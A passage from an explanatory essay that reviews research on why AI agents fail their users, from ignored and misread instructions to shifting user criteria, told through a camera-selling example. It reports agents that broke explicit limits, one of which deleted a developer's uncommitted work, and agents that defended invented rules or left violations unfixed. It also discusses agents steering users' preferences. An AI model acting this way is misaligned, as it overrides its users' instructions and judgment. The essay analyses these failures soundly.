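| Letting a default habit override an explicit constraint | 2.44% | Ignored instruction |

The largest share, "failure to follow", probably includes some misread instructions. Tang and colleagues use this label when the instruction was clear and no more specific cause fitted. You can tell from a log that the developer gave a clear instruction, but not always that the agent interpreted it correctly. Even so, in more than a third of the episodes the developer's wording was not the obvious cause. The Reddit study by Mittal and colleagues can't confirm this share because it sorted failures by what the agent did, not by cause.

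The label was more common in sessions run from the command line (48.50%) than in code editors (29.96%), while underspecified instructions were less common on the command line (11.15%) than in editors (17.65%). Developers tend to hand over broader tasks on the command line, which is closer to the seller's position, but the two settings also involved different agents and work.

The study has no category for instructions that were clear but mistaken, or for developers who changed their minds, so it can't show how common those causes are. Some of these episodes may appear under other labels.

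Apparent misreadings often seem to come from gaps in the instructions. Agents acted on a wrong interpretation of the request in 26.95% of episodes, and the model attributed 44.10% of these to an underspecified instruction. In one such episode, a developer asked whether they could paginate a page of memes. The agent made the page scroll endlessly, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

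In most episodes (90.50%), the developer lost only effort and trust. Eleven episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work.

Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a resolution that was visible in the conversation. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The episodes where no resolution was visible may have ended well or badly, since developers seldom confirm that something now works. The self-correction figure is probably too low for agents in general, because the study counts only failures that a developer voiced. It mostly leaves out mistakes that an agent caught before anyone complained, as well as those that developers quietly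 fixed or never noticed.

Failures also tended to recur. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. The same kinds of failure tended to return, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign that problems persist until somebody deals with their source. That is plausible, but difficult projects and developers who complain readily would produce the same pattern even if every problem had been fixed.

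The cause labels are the least reliable part. On 100 episodes, the model's labels matched two researchers' agreed labels 72% of the time. Before discussing their differences, the researchers had agreed only 65% of the time. If trained people with a full transcript disagree on the cause in about a third of cases, the seller should treat her own diagnosis as a guess to test.

### Why new wording doesn't cure an ignored instruction

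If an agent already had the information in an instruction and acted against it, rewriting the instruction more clearly doesn't give it anything it lacked. Tang and colleagues found agents that ignored requests to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval, even after the developer had repeatedly objected. Developers complained less often per message over the period studied, but a growing share of their complaints were about broken constraints.

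The seller should first check whether the agent still had the instruction. Long conversations can exceed what a model can process at once, so many systems replace the earlier part with a summary, which can omit a rule. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates this effect. An operator told an agent to plan the reversal of a failed software release but not to carry it out on the live system. The researchers ran the task with and without the prohibition in the record, and kept everything else the same. The first two steps were identical in both runs. At the third, after a trial of the reversal had failed and the forbidden tool had become available, the agent went against the prohibition only in the run where the record no longer contained it.

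Repeating the rule in exactly the same words can help to show why the agent broke it. If the agent had lost the rule, the reminder should restore the right behaviour. If the agent had misread it, it will probably misread it again. If the agent restates the rule correctly and then breaks it again, the wording is not the problem. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies agents' behaviour using a similar distinction between constraints that an agent observes again after a reminder and constraints that it knows but never applies.

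Software can look for the breach itself. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) extracts the set of instructions I from an agent's record and compares each with the final outputs N. A violation exists if some output n fails to satisfy some instruction i:

∃ i ∈ I, n ∈ N : ¬followed(i, n)

This finds the broken rule, but the formula holds whether the agent misread, lost or ignored the rule, so the seller would still need the reminder test.

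Showing an agent the consequences of its mistake doesn't always work either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined why coding agents left requirements unmet after receiving reports of what a user would see go wrong. In 21% of the audited failures, the agent ran a check that displayed the violation and then changed nothing. In 25%, it defended a rule it had invented against the project's rule. In another 11%, it fixed the reported case but left the underlying rule unmet. The seller's agent could make a similar mistake if it apologised for this parcel and then promised to post the camera to somebody else.

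She therefore needs a remedy that works whether or not the agent cooperates. She can set the listing to collection only, if the marketplace allows it, or require her own approval before her account accepts an offer. New wording can still help if she also told the agent to sell as fast as possible. The agent may have broken one instruction to satisfy the other, and she can tell it which takes priority.

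### Finding the reading at fault

When a misreading probably caused the failure, someone still has to find out which misreading it was. An agent may have interpreted a dozen remarks by the time its user objects, and the objection may not point to any of them. Finding the earlier reading, instruction or step that caused a failure is called localization. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a localization method called Loci.

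1. List the candidates, meaning everything the user might want, such as all the flights on a given day.
2. Treat each reading as a constraint that allows some candidates and excludes the rest. If a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the agent records "before 6 p.m.", it has excluded the right flight, and every later proposal will be wrong.
3. When the user rejects a proposal, remove it from the list. Something earlier must have been wrong, but the rejection doesn't reveal what.
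4. Give each remaining candidate a weight for how well it fits the recorded readings, then scale the weights so that they add up to one.
5. Give each reading a corruption score, which is the total probability of the candidates it excludes. A reading that rules out many plausible explanations of the rejection is a likely culprit.
6. Keep the reading with the highest score if that score is low, ask the user about it if the score is middling, and drop it without asking if the score is high. Then consider the next one.

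In symbols, let ρᵢ be the trust placed in reading i beforehand, p₀(x) the prior probability of candidate x, and qᵢ(x) an error weight, which reflects how likely a mistake would be to produce this particular reading if the user wanted x. Each reading contributes a factor Lᵢ(x) to the candidate's weight:

Lᵢ(x) = ρᵢ if reading i allows x, and (1 − ρᵢ) × qᵢ(x) if it excludes x

The probability b(x) of a candidate and the score cᵢ of a reading are then:

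b(x) = p₀(x) × L₁(x) × L₂(x) × … / (the sum of the same product over all remaining candidates)

cᵢ = the sum of b(x) over every x that reading i excludes

This is Bayesian updating again, applied to the agent's own record of what the user meant.

Suppose the seller's agent works from three readings after her first complaint: she must meet the buyer in person, she wants at least $300, and she wants the sale done by Friday. It finds the only offer that satisfies all three, but she turns it down, leaving four other offers. For illustration, the agent trusts each reading at 0.9, gives every offer the same prior, and sets every error weight to 1.

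| Offer | Readings it breaks | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Meet in person | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.32 |
| B | Meet in person | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.32 |
| C | At least $300 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.32 |
| D | At least $300, done by Friday | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.04 |

The weights add up to 0.252. The score for meeting in person is (0.081 + 0.081) / 0.252, or about 0.64. The score for the $300 minimum is (0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252, or about 0.36, and the score for Friday is 0.009 / 0.252, or about 0.04. The scores add up to slightly more than one because offer D counts against two readings.

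If the agent asks about any score between 0.2 and 0.8, it first asks her whether she has to meet the buyer. If she says no, it drops that reading, and offers A and B become possible again. If she says yes, only C and D are left. Both are below $300, so the score for the price reading rises to 1, and the agent drops her minimum without asking.

That last step is alarming. She may have turned the offer down because the buyer was rude or had no ratings, and neither explanation is on the list. Loci measures the harm from a mistake in extra turns of conversation, but wrongly dropping a price limit could harm her much more than an extra turn would. Morosini and colleagues allow for other measures. An agent with authority to sell should always ask before dropping a limit on money.

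### How well Loci performs

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on the game of 20 Questions, where an assistant identifies a hidden target, such as an animal or a food, by asking yes/no questions. They deliberately corrupted some of the assistant's readings so that they knew which ones were wrong. At the highest error rate, where they tried to corrupt each reading with a probability of one half, the reading Loci ranked as most likely to be wrong was in fact wrong in 74.4% of failed games. The figure was 62.8% for the strongest alternative, which counts how many candidates become possible again when one reading is removed.

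These figures are less impressive than they look, because so many readings were wrong that a random pick was right 54.9% of the time. At the lowest error rate, Loci and simple counting were each right in about half of the failed games, and random picks were right in about a quarter. When each game contained exactly one error, counting did slightly better than Loci (73.7% versus 71.9%). Loci does better than counting when several readings are wrong at once.

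In a freer version, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, generated its own questions and mistakes. After a first wrong guess, Loci needed 46–79% fewer additional turns than the strongest alternative to reach the right answer, depending on the subject. Part of that reduction came from dropping some readings without asking the user, which the alternatives could not do. When every method had to check each suspect reading with the user, the reduction was 35–50%.

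How freely an agent should drop readings depends on how easily it can get the information back. In a test with 200 bird species, dropping every suspect reading took an average of 217 turns, compared with about 21 for the mixed policy. But in simulated requests for hotels and restaurants, dropping them all was the most efficient policy, because the user could simply restate a requirement.

The same small model was poor at diagnosing its own misreadings. When it chose which readings to check, recovery took 21.2 turns on average, compared with 12.5 when Loci chose. Checking in random order took about as long as the model's own choices in the main experiment. Morosini and colleagues suspect that whatever caused the mistakes also distorts the diagnosis, so they recommend a separate controller for repairs. They didn't test whether a stronger model would do better, and current models are far more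 capable than this one.

The method assumes a finite list of candidates that includes what the user really wants. That assumption suits flights and hotel bookings but is hard to meet for a seller who had never thought about lost parcels. The method also assumes that her wishes stay fixed, so it would treat a change of mind as a misreading. Finally, it assumes that users answer checking questions correctly, as they always did in the tests, but the seller might insist on meeting the buyer today and feel differently when a better offer arrives tomorrow.

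Loci has another limit that matters for the original camera sale. It looks for readings that exclude what the user wants, but an agent that takes "would rather meet" too loosely still allows a sale in a café. Loci could therefore find an overly strict reading adopted after her complaint, but not the loose one that may have led her to complain.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's log

Loci examines what an agent thought its user meant. Related research looks for the faulty step in the agent's log, such as a bad search, a wrong calculation or a misleading message to another agent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this failure attribution and defines it as identifying the decisive step that introduced the failure. A log may have hundreds of steps, and experts may disagree about which was decisive.

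*DeFA* (2026) considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at a given step, and whether doing so would have made the task succeed. In one of its examples, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16 and gets the comparison wrong, and the answer at step 19 gives the wrong count. *DeFA* attributes the failure to step 16 rather than step 19, where a user would first see the error.

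*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes another approach, AgentRx, in which a model writes conditions that a correct run should meet and checks every step against them. Accuracy is still modest. In *FALAT*, Rafi and Kim (2026) identified the decisive step in 46.0% of automatically generated failures and 29.1% of harder, hand-crafted ones, beating the methods they compared against. Some studies also report how often a method names the right agent, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a coarser measure because a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

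Most of these methods look for one decisive error. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) observe that failed runs often contain several errors, with early ones making later ones more likely. They used logs that people had already annotated to build a graph of which kinds of error tend to lead to which others. They tested some of the links by repairing the earlier error and replaying what followed. A model then searches a new log for errors, and uses the graph to search it again for further ones.

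EDGE is better at naming kinds of error than at finding where they happened. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of logs, the F1 score for naming errors, which balances missed errors against false alarms, rose from 33.5 to 42.1 out of 100. Accuracy at locating them fell from 35.7% to 30.2%. Several other models improved at locating errors on the same logs, though mostly from a low starting point. Hou and colleagues want people to review the results, especially when the stakes are high.

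These percentages are not directly comparable to Loci's 74.4%, because Loci chose among about five readings, roughly half of them wrong, while the log methods often choose among dozens of steps.

The log methods also need a standard for what counts as an error, which their test tasks usually supply as a correct answer. In the camera sale, the agent may have followed the instructions it had at every step. It received an offer above the minimum and accepted it. A search for the faulty step would find nothing if the cause was a gap, a mistaken instruction or a change of mind. The search would be more useful if the agent had ignored an instruction, because it could show when the agent dropped or broke the rule. Developers with thousands of failed logs have good reason to automate that search, but the seller has perhaps thirty messages and can read them herself.

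## How a failure changes what people know and want

The diagnosis may show that the agent did nothing wrong under its instructions. The seller then has to decide what she wants, and she may have had no earlier intention to restore. Her reaction to the $340 sale may reveal something she already felt, give her a new preference, or change the standard by which she judges any sale.

Planners and designers described this long before there were AI agents. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that many problems of social policy can't be fully stated until somebody has ideas for solving them. Poverty, for example, is one problem if the answer is a stronger economy and another if the answer is better schools. They argued from the nature of planning and reported no experiment. In *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön (1983) described how professionals make a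 move, see how the situation responds, and revise their view of the problem. His evidence was detailed accounts of people at work, such as an architecture teacher reworking a student's design for a school on a slope. In *Creativity in the Design Process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) had nine experienced industrial designers think aloud as they worked, and found that the designers' understanding of the problem and their ideas for a solution developed together.

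These accounts describe skilled people who do the work themselves and get feedback on every move. Someone who delegates a task gets feedback less often and later, sometimes only after the agent has made a promise in her name.

### Revealing, creating or changing a wish

In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) draw on this tradition to argue that some tasks will need human participation however capable AI becomes. They use "target" to mean whatever determines what counts as success. A person who asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop might then ask for a brighter image, which changes the result. She might ask for several rough versions first, which changes the method. Or she might see the pictures and realise she wants a warm neighbourhood café, which changes the target.

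Ordinary optimisation keeps the first target, G₀, throughout. Fourati and colleagues instead let the next target depend on the whole history of the interaction, H_t, including the examples the person has seen and how she judged them:

G_{t+1} = Φ(H_t)

Here Φ stands for whatever process updates the target. The formula doesn't specify how that process works, so it is more a way of stating the claim than a model that could predict what anyone wants.

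Fourati and colleagues distinguish three forms of change. Interaction reveals a target a person already had but had not put into words, refines a broad aim into specific criteria, or "constitutes" a target by forming or replacing the standard itself. Refinement falls somewhere between revealing a wish and creating one. Separating the forming of a standard from its replacement helps with recovery, because only replacement leaves an old instruction for the user to withdraw.

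| What the failure did | Camera example | Evidence for it | What might have prevented the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed a wish | She has never wanted strangers to have her address, but nobody asked | She would have given the same answer before the sale, and her past behaviour agrees with it | A specific question |
| Created a wish | She had no view on who should pay for a lost parcel | Beforehand she had no answer or an unstable one, and her later view depends on which offers she saw | An example or an explanation |
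| Changed a standard | She put a quick sale first and now puts a trustworthy buyer first | She stated the old standard earlier, and she now judges past results differently | Perhaps nothing, since the agent followed what she wanted then |

Her memory is weak evidence of what she originally wanted. Fourati and colleagues warn that people may adopt a priority that a system suggested and later see it as their own. A message she wrote before the sale is more reliable.

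An experiment could do better by varying the examples people see. If interaction only reveals wishes, people who start with similar wishes should finish with similar ones, whichever examples they see. If interaction also helps create wishes, different sequences of examples should lead to different wishes. Fourati and colleagues suggest following experts as they revise a scientific chart with an AI assistant and recording how their standards change, but haven't run such a study. They accept that no single sign would settle the question, because unstable preferences and newly learned facts can produce the same patterns. It would help to assign the sequences at random and ask participants again a week later what they want.

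Even an agent that could predict what the seller would eventually want might not be able to start there. In Fourati and colleagues' café example, an agent correctly predicts the user's final preference and draws the neighbourhood café at once. The user may still reject the picture because she hasn't made the comparisons that would have won her over. Fourati and colleagues add that the chance of predicting a whole path of changing targets falls exponentially with its length. For example, an agent that predicts each of ten changes with 90% accuracy gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

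The second argument is weaker than it seems. An agent doesn't have to predict every change of mind to arrange a sale that the seller will be happy with, and there may be many such sales for a used camera. The café example is more persuasive, but it is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how often people turn down what they would later have chosen.

### Criteria drift

The best-known evidence that people's standards change as they look at results comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), who called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They studied how developers check language model output, using a tool they had built called EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria for good output and writes several automatic checks for each. The user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

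Nine practitioners who had deployed language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. The researchers supplied 100 tweets and a prompt that told a model to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet and describe each entity in a sentence. The prompt also told the model not to extract hashtags. Participants could change the task, and one switched to judging the tweets' sentiment.

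Participants needed criteria to mark an output good or bad, but they worked out their criteria by marking outputs and explaining what was wrong with the bad ones. The two who chose to mark some outputs before choosing any criteria were glad they had, and one of them found rules that the prompt didn't contain. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But marking some outputs first didn't settle the criteria, because people kept refining them as they marked more.

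Shankar and colleagues observed two types of drift among their nine participants. Five added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns.

Two participants meant different things by the hashtag rule. Given a tweet with #Nike, one didn't want Nike extracted at all, while the other wanted it extracted without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. The first had worked out what they meant only after marking several outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant puzzling over hashtags.

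Drift also makes old judgments unreliable. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. An agent that learned from those marks would learn a standard its user had already abandoned. At the end, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well the checks agreed with their marks. The ratings ran from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

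Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, since participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced, and a new model or prompt would produce something else. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing what a standard means. That is plausible, but a 40-minute session can't show that criteria never settle, and only three participants went back for another round or stopped because they were satisfied or tired. The study is stronger evidence that people should expect to revise their first criteria. Shankar and colleagues note that teachers also change a marking scheme when they see what students get wrong.

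Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, found similar drift in tasks that didn't involve hashtags. Twelve people who used language models as evaluators at work spent 25 minutes refining a model's scores for simulated patients, essays, products or job candidates. They discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Some knew they wanted a change but couldn't put it into words. Several researchers worked on both this study and the first one, so the two aren't fully independent.

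Chopra and colleagues responded with Attune, a system that compares records in pairs, scores them, and derives draft criteria and rules for the user to edit. Users therefore do not have to write a full list in advance, but the first criteria they consider come from the system.

### Learning from results or fitting to them

People who revise their criteria after seeing a few outputs may be learning what they want. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) object that these people may also be fitting their standards to those particular outputs, much as a machine-learning model can overfit by memorising quirks of its training data.

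The researchers interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had received help with their diet or their maths. Each participant read three requests in their own field, such as one for dietary advice about Crohn's disease. For each request, they spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then about 15 minutes reading answers from three models and revising or adding to the criteria. Five language models also wrote criteria before and after seeing the answers.

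Reading the answers influenced the criteria people wrote. Beforehand, neither group of experts wrote any criteria about visual formatting. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote 1.4 on average and the teachers 1.8. After reading an answer that opened by saying a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, one dietitian added a criterion that answers should give this verdict right away. Experts, lay people and models all began to write criteria for features the answers already had. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that people who see the same information tend to revise their beliefs in the same direction.

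Experts and lay people also wrote criteria for what the answers lacked or got wrong. They can't have copied these criteria from the answers, which counts against the objection. After one answer recommended particular diets for losing weight, a dietitian added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. A lay participant asked for a specific calorie threshold. The language models wrote no criteria of this kind and mostly described what they had been shown. In one case, a model wrote that answers should explain the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wrote that they should leave the term out.

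So people were doing more than fitting, but the study doesn't show how much more. Everyone in a field saw the same three answers to each request, so nobody knows whether different answers would have led to different criteria. Also, no group spent the second period thinking without seeing any answers, so some of the new criteria may have come from the extra time alone. Someone can really want bullet points even if a bulleted list prompted the wish. The test of a new criterion is whether the person still endorses it for results that didn't help form it.

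Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output, then return to look for errors and omissions. This gives them a record they can use to notice drift. The seller can do the same by writing down what she wants before she reads the agent's next batch of offers.

### Questions, examples and explanations

If a failure can create a wish, an agent could try to help its user form that wish before anything goes wrong. Researchers use the term preference construction for forming a preference during a task rather than reporting one already held. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that most agents treat their users as experts who can answer any question about what they want. But a novice who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, can't say which depth she prefers.

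Their model, CoPref, borrows a distinction from economics between three types of feature:

- Search features, such as price, on which people can state a preference as soon as somebody asks.
- Experience features, on which they need to see examples first.
- Credence features, on which they need a technical explanation.

At turn t of the conversation, the user's preference state S_t is the set of features, out of the full set F, on which she has formed a preference. S_t starts small, and a feature joins it when the agent mentions that feature in a way that suits its type. An experience feature, for instance, joins when the agent gives an example, but not when it asks a question. For the camera seller, the minimum price is a search feature. How she feels about a buyer with no ratings may be an experience feature, and the agent would have to explain whether ordinary postage covers a lost camera.

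Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question directly or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Often one person could answer a question about a feature directly while another needed an example, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of which features to ask about and which to illustrate.

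These percentages count any answer that wasn't blank. They don't show that the preference was stable or that the person would have acted on it. Offering people examples also probably encourages them to ask for them.

The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which an agent recommends clothes, films or books to simulated users who follow the CoPref rules. Each field has 100 users, and each user has one target item drawn from records of what real people bought, watched or read. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue, and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the preferences she has formed so far. The agent and user succeed if she picks the target, so they can fail even when the target is on the agent's list.

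None of the five models tested got above 56% in any field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start, but the model and user together succeeded only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation. Some agents left out or misdescribed the features that users needed in order to choose. Others did too little to help users form preferences. GPT-5.2, for example, asked a median of nine clarifying questions, but such questions help only with search features.

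CoShop tests a narrower kind of construction than its name suggests. The target item fixes each simulated user's preferred value for every feature from the beginning, and the conversation determines only which of these values she knows. Once she has formed a preference, she never changes or forgets it. In the terms used above, this is closer to revealing wishes than to creating them, and it leaves out changes of standard. Real users would probably be harder to help, though they can also do things the simulated ones can't, such as asking a friend or looking up lug depth.

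### Preferences that appear partway through a task

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on more kinds of change. It contains 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel bookings, in which a language model plays a user with four types of preference. Two of these types are forms of underspecification, where the user has a preference but doesn't mention it at first. The table gives the average scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models overall, with a standard prompt. A score of 1 means the agent satisfied every preference of that type in the tasks it completed.

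| Type of preference | What the simulated user does | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | Has a firm requirement and states it only if asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | Has a flexible preference and says so only if the agent has trouble meeting it | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | Wants something unavailable and accepts an alternative once the agent explains | 0.82 | 0.61 |
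| Triggered | Forms a preference only when the agent mentions the relevant feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

In one example of a triggered preference, a user shopping for running shoes has never heard of carbon-fibre plates but wants them once the agent mentions a shoe that has them. An agent can't discover such a preference by asking what else matters to her. Scoring accounts for part of the gap between the types, because an agent that misses a soft preference still gets partial credit.

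Agents usually completed the tasks but seldom satisfied every preference. The best rate of perfect outcomes was 29.1% in shopping and 21% in travel, where each task had more than twice as many preferences. Prompting agents to decide before each step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user made little difference to the stronger models. The weakest, Llama 3.1 70B, asked so many questions that its completion rate on travel tasks fell from 95.7% to 22.5%.

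*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest type for every model in both shopping and travel. Its figures support this for shopping, where no model scored above 0.30 on them, but in travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly lower on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones. The shopping figures are also uncertain because the 100 tasks contain only about 35 triggered preferences, and the paper is inconsistent about whether each task was run once or three times. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

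The simulated users limit both tests more seriously. In *ACCORD*, the user reveals a triggered preference only if the agent mentions the exact feature, and deflects general questions. A real person might notice the feature in a photograph, or hear about it and decide she doesn't care, but the simulated user always wants it because the designers wrote the preference in advance. A high score in either test shows that an agent can draw out prewritten preferences. Studies with real people would be needed to show that an agent can help someone form a preference she will still hold after the purchase.

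### When help becomes steering

An agent's choice of examples also influences which preferences a person forms. Fourati and colleagues mention the compromise effect, in which adding an option makes another one look like a sensible middle choice. Suppose the seller is hesitating between $300 from a buyer she can meet and $330 from one who wants the camera posted with tracking. If the agent adds an offer of $345 from abroad with no tracking, the $330 offer may seem moderate, although nothing about it has changed. The agent has said nothing false and may simply have listed every offer it received.

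The influence can also be deliberate, or at least benefit somebody. A marketplace that earns a fee on postage might build an agent that shows plenty of successful deliveries. Fourati and colleagues also cite earlier research on a subtler danger, that an agent may learn to change users' preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy if developers assume preferences are fixed and reward it for satisfying users. They use the term "target collapse" for when people narrow what they consider too early, which can leave different people wanting the same few things that the system happened to offer.

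They think some of this influence is unavoidable, because an agent that shows no examples and explains nothing can't help a person form a preference. They distinguish influence from manipulation, which they define as steering a person's judgment in a way that undermines her ability to recognise, inspect, contest or redirect what the agent is doing. By this standard, the marketplace's agent could show successful deliveries if it said why it had chosen them and gave her an easy way to see the failed ones.

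This distinction is useful but hard to apply to explanations. The seller asks whether ordinary postage covers a lost camera because she doesn't know, so she would struggle to notice a slanted answer. An agent therefore has the most influence where its user most needs help. Chopra and colleagues report that the eight professionals who tried Attune quickly came to trust the criteria it had derived. They may have been right to, but quick trust would look the same if the criteria had been skewed.

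Neither CoShop nor *ACCORD* can detect steering, because their simulated users have fixed wishes. An agent can fail to draw out a preference but can't talk these users into a false one. The experiment that could show whether interaction creates preferences would also measure steering. If people with similar starting wishes end up wanting whatever earns the agent's developer the most, that is good evidence that the agent steered them, even if they are all satisfied.

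Until somebody runs such experiments, users can take simple precautions. Fourati and colleagues want systems to let people compare alternatives, inspect how their aims have changed, and go back to earlier ones. The seller can keep her earlier list of criteria, ask to see the offers the agent would have rejected, and check any important explanation with a source that gains nothing from the sale.

### The seller's criteria after two failures

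After the first failure, the seller cancels the $340 sale and gives the agent firmer instructions to sell in person for at least $300. The agent finds a local buyer at $310, gives him the seller's home address, and agrees to let him collect the camera at 9 p.m. Although the agent has followed both rules, the seller is more upset than she was about the parcel.

| | Before the first failure | After the first | After the second |
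|---|---|---|---|
| Price | At least $300 | At least $300 | At least $300 after postage and insurance |
| Handover | Would rather meet | Must meet | In a public place by day, or by tracked and insured post |
| Buyer | No view | No view | Good ratings, if she posts the camera |
| Home address | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Never without asking her |

She probably always had the rule about her address. When she sold a bicycle last year, she suggested meeting at the station, and she would have told the agent the same if it had asked. The insurance requirement is new, because until the first offer she had never thought about who would bear the loss of a parcel. Her standard for the handover has changed twice. First she turned a preference for meeting in person into a rule. Then she realized that she had wanted to meet in person mainly to feel safe, and that a visit to her home at night didn't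 make her feel safe.

She now sees the first sale differently too. If postage and insurance had cost $25, the $340 offer would have left her with $315, and she would accept it today from a buyer with good ratings. Her original objection was sincere, but an agent that took it to mean she never posts anything would now be wrong. An agent that had considered only whether "would rather meet" was firm or soft would also be wrong, because her preference turns out to depend on the buyer and the insurance.

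The criteria in the last column may still fit her two bad experiences too closely. She should try them on an offer that resembles neither failure before she asks the agent to keep them for future sales. Suppose a buyer with excellent ratings offers $350, will pay for tracked and insured post, and wants to try the camera for a week before sending the money. She would refuse this offer, although it meets every criterion on her list.

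## Exploring the cases the first instructions missed

The seller found a gap in her criteria by inventing a buyer who wants to try the camera for a week before paying. People lose much less by inventing such cases than by meeting them in a real sale, but most don't invent many without help.

### How people test instructions on their own

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, gave people without AI training a tool for improving a chatbot by rewriting its prompt. The tool supported systematic testing, but participants mostly tried whatever occurred to them. They expected the chatbot to respond to instructions as a person would, and they generalised too readily from what they saw. The seller would make a similar mistake if she added "don't ship", watched the agent refuse one request for shipping, and considered the problem solved.

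That study dates from the time of GPT-3. Models now follow instructions far better, but people's testing seems to have improved less. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginners who wrote prompts for code. They struggled to write and edit prompts even when software checked the results for them, so knowing that a prompt had failed was often not enough for them to fix it. In *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts*, a 2026 study of 3D-modelling tools, some users stopped after one attempt even though the result was imperfect.

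Lee and Kahng (2025) tested this more directly in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*. They asked 16 students, all with some background in AI, to write instructions for a model that moderates comments. When the students had to invent their own test comments, only about a quarter of those comments exposed a fault. Four students revised their instructions without changing the model's decision on any of 20 comments that the researchers had held back.

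Professionals take shortcuts too. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners. One described three developers who sent about 100 queries in sessions of an hour or two and adopted the prompt if the results looked good. Another said human review of the outputs was feasible only about once a month.

### From one failure to a rule

A user can begin by spending a few minutes listing every failure she knows of and sorting them by what would have prevented each one. In both of the seller's failures, the agent exposed her to a stranger she had no reason to trust, so she should also think about what else a stranger could do. She might then think of the buyer who wants to borrow the camera. Sorting the failures by where they happened, which is the usual mistake, would suggest only one new rule about the post and another about timekeeping. Since she has only two failures to sort, she can add other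 people's, such as the six kinds in the camera study.

Changing one condition at a time helps show what made a case bad. The seller takes the $340 sale, changes one detail, and decides whether she would accept the new version. She can also try the new version on a copy of the agent and compare the answers.

Changing one condition at a time can mislead her when two conditions matter together. Suppose the original buyer had no ratings and the parcel had no insurance. If she adds only insurance, she still refuses because of the buyer. If she gives the buyer good ratings instead, she still refuses because the parcel is uninsured. She might conclude that she never wants to post the camera, although she would happily send an insured parcel to a buyer with good ratings. Trying every combination would reveal this, but six yes-or-no conditions have 64 combinations, compared with seven cases when she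 changes one at a time. She can test fewer than 64 cases by changing one detail at a time from two starting points, improving the offer she refused and worsening one she likes.

Once she suspects a reason for the failure, she can keep it fixed and vary everything else to see how widely it applies. Lee and Kahng built a system that does this. In their example, a bank's chatbot refuses to explain how to manage a credit score during a job search because it treats the question as one about employment. The user marks the refusal as wrong and explains that the bot should answer questions about credit scores even when they mention jobs. The system then generates three similar questions for her to judge, suggests a change to the instructions, and reruns all the saved cases.

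The reason and the similar cases seem to help. Lee and Kahng ran simulations in which fixed rules stood in for a user's opinions. One round of revision raised accuracy on the held-back comments from 40.3% to 50.2%, but only to 42.8% without the reason and the similar cases. In the study with students, the model's decisions matched the students' judgments better with the full system than with a plain editor, with F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.56. The plain editor lacked both suggested wording and generated cases, so it isn't clear which made the difference. The students judged the held-back comments after using the system, so the cases they had seen may have influenced their standards.

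### Simulated buyers

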